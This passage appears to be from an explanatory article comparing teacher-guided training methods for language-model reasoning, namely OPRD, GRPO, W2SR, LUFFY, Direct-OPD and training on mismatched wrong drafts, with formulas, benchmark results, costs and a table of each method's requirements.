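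g + λ × (d · g) × d

This enlarges the part of g that lies along d and leaves the rest alone. Here is one position in a successful rollout that continued with "factor", using the standard setting λ = 0.5:

| | "factor" | "list" | "guess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary update, g | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Teacher's direction, d | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Addition from OPRD | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
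| New update | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the rollout had failed, all the signs in g would be reversed, and OPRD would push the learner away from "factor" more strongly, against the teacher. The checker's result sets the direction of the update, so the teacher's change only has to identify which choices matter. Reversing the sign of d changes nothing in the formula, because d appears in it twice. The teacher's direction matters only early in training, when Park and colleagues use a smaller λ for updates that oppose the teacher.

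With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, OPRD trained a Qwen3-8B learner to an average of 51.9 percent over four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and ordinary on-policy distillation each averaged 39.4 percent. These scores are averages over five checkpoints, the first after only 30 steps, so they reflect how quickly the learner improves as well as its final score. OPRD takes 11.9 percent more time than GRPO, not counting the teacher's RL.

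Like GRPO, OPRD gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, because g is then zero and there is nothing to enlarge. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter learner that seldom produced a valid answer to logic puzzles, OPRD stayed below 20 percent, while ordinary distillation, which needs no reward, reached 40.5 percent. The teacher's change can also include irrelevant habits. On one puzzle, RL had made the teacher's answers much shorter, and the learner also shortened its answers and stalled at 52.5 percent. When Park and colleagues measured the change from a checkpoint after most of the shortening, the learner reached 89.5 percent.

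Park and colleagues also compared several methods on the same 8-billion-parameter learners, averaging AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle:

| Training | Percent solved |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2 |
| Self-distillation, with the teacher's correct draft in the prompt | 21.7 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 45.4 |
| W2SR, correct solutions only | 48.6 |
| GRPO with the teacher's rollouts mixed into the groups at first | 54.2 |
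| OPRD | 60.8 |

The second-best method resembles LUFFY but uses the smaller model's rollouts, so mixing in another model's solutions doesn't require a teacher larger than the learner. However, the "weak" teachers in this test were weak only in size, since they averaged 44 percent, over three times the learners' starting score.

Direct-OPD's poor results conflict with the gains that Feng and colleagues reported. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original paper, which warns that the best settings depend on the models. Their comparison is weak evidence about how the methods rank, because they developed the winning method and did not retune the other methods' settings.

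### What each method requires

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Must it be right? | Must it address the same problem? | Cost | What limits the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | One label per example | No | Yes | Fine-tuning | Copied errors |
| W2SR | A full solution | No, but correct solutions work better | Yes | 1/25 of GRPO's time in one case, plus the teacher's RL | Copied errors, with no reward to correct them |
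| LUFFY | A full solution | Yes | Yes | 77 hours on 8 GPUs, plus the teacher's solutions | The supply of correct solutions |
| Direct-OPD | Token probabilities before and after RL | Its RL must have helped | Yes, it scores the learner's own solution | 4 hours on 8 GPUs, plus the teacher's RL | What the teacher's RL discovered |
| OPRD | Token probabilities before and after RL | No, but better-trained teachers help more | Yes, as above | 12% more time than GRPO, plus the teacher's RL | No signal when all rewards are equal |
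| Mismatched-wrong | A full solution | No, wrong ones did better | No | About 30 hours on one GPU, plus the drafts | No signal when all rewards are equal |

Mismatched-wrong requires the least of the second model, which needs no RL training and whose solutions can be wrong and to different problems. It also works with any pair of models, because a draft is only text. Direct-OPD and OPRD compare probabilities token by token, which is simple only when the two models use the same tokenizer. Deng's Mistral learner and Qwen draft model use different ones.

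The other methods require more but have larger reported gains. LUFFY beat ordinary RL by 4.6 points and OPRD beat it by 12.5, compared with Deng's 1.2. We can't use these figures to rank the methods because they come from different learners, problems and benchmarks. No study has compared any of these methods with mismatched-wrong on the same learner. The comparison by Park and colleagues comes closest, but it includes neither mismatched-wrong nor LUFFY.

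W2SR would take the least compute to add. Deng's draft model has already written 32 solutions to each training problem, and many of them must be correct. Fine-tuning Mathstral-7B on one correct solution per problem should take far less than the 30 hours of an RL run. If the result matched or beat 71.98 percent on MATH-500, the draft model's correct solutions would be more useful as training targets than its wrong ones are as context. That outcome is far from certain, because the draft model has not had the RL training that made W2SR's teachers effective.
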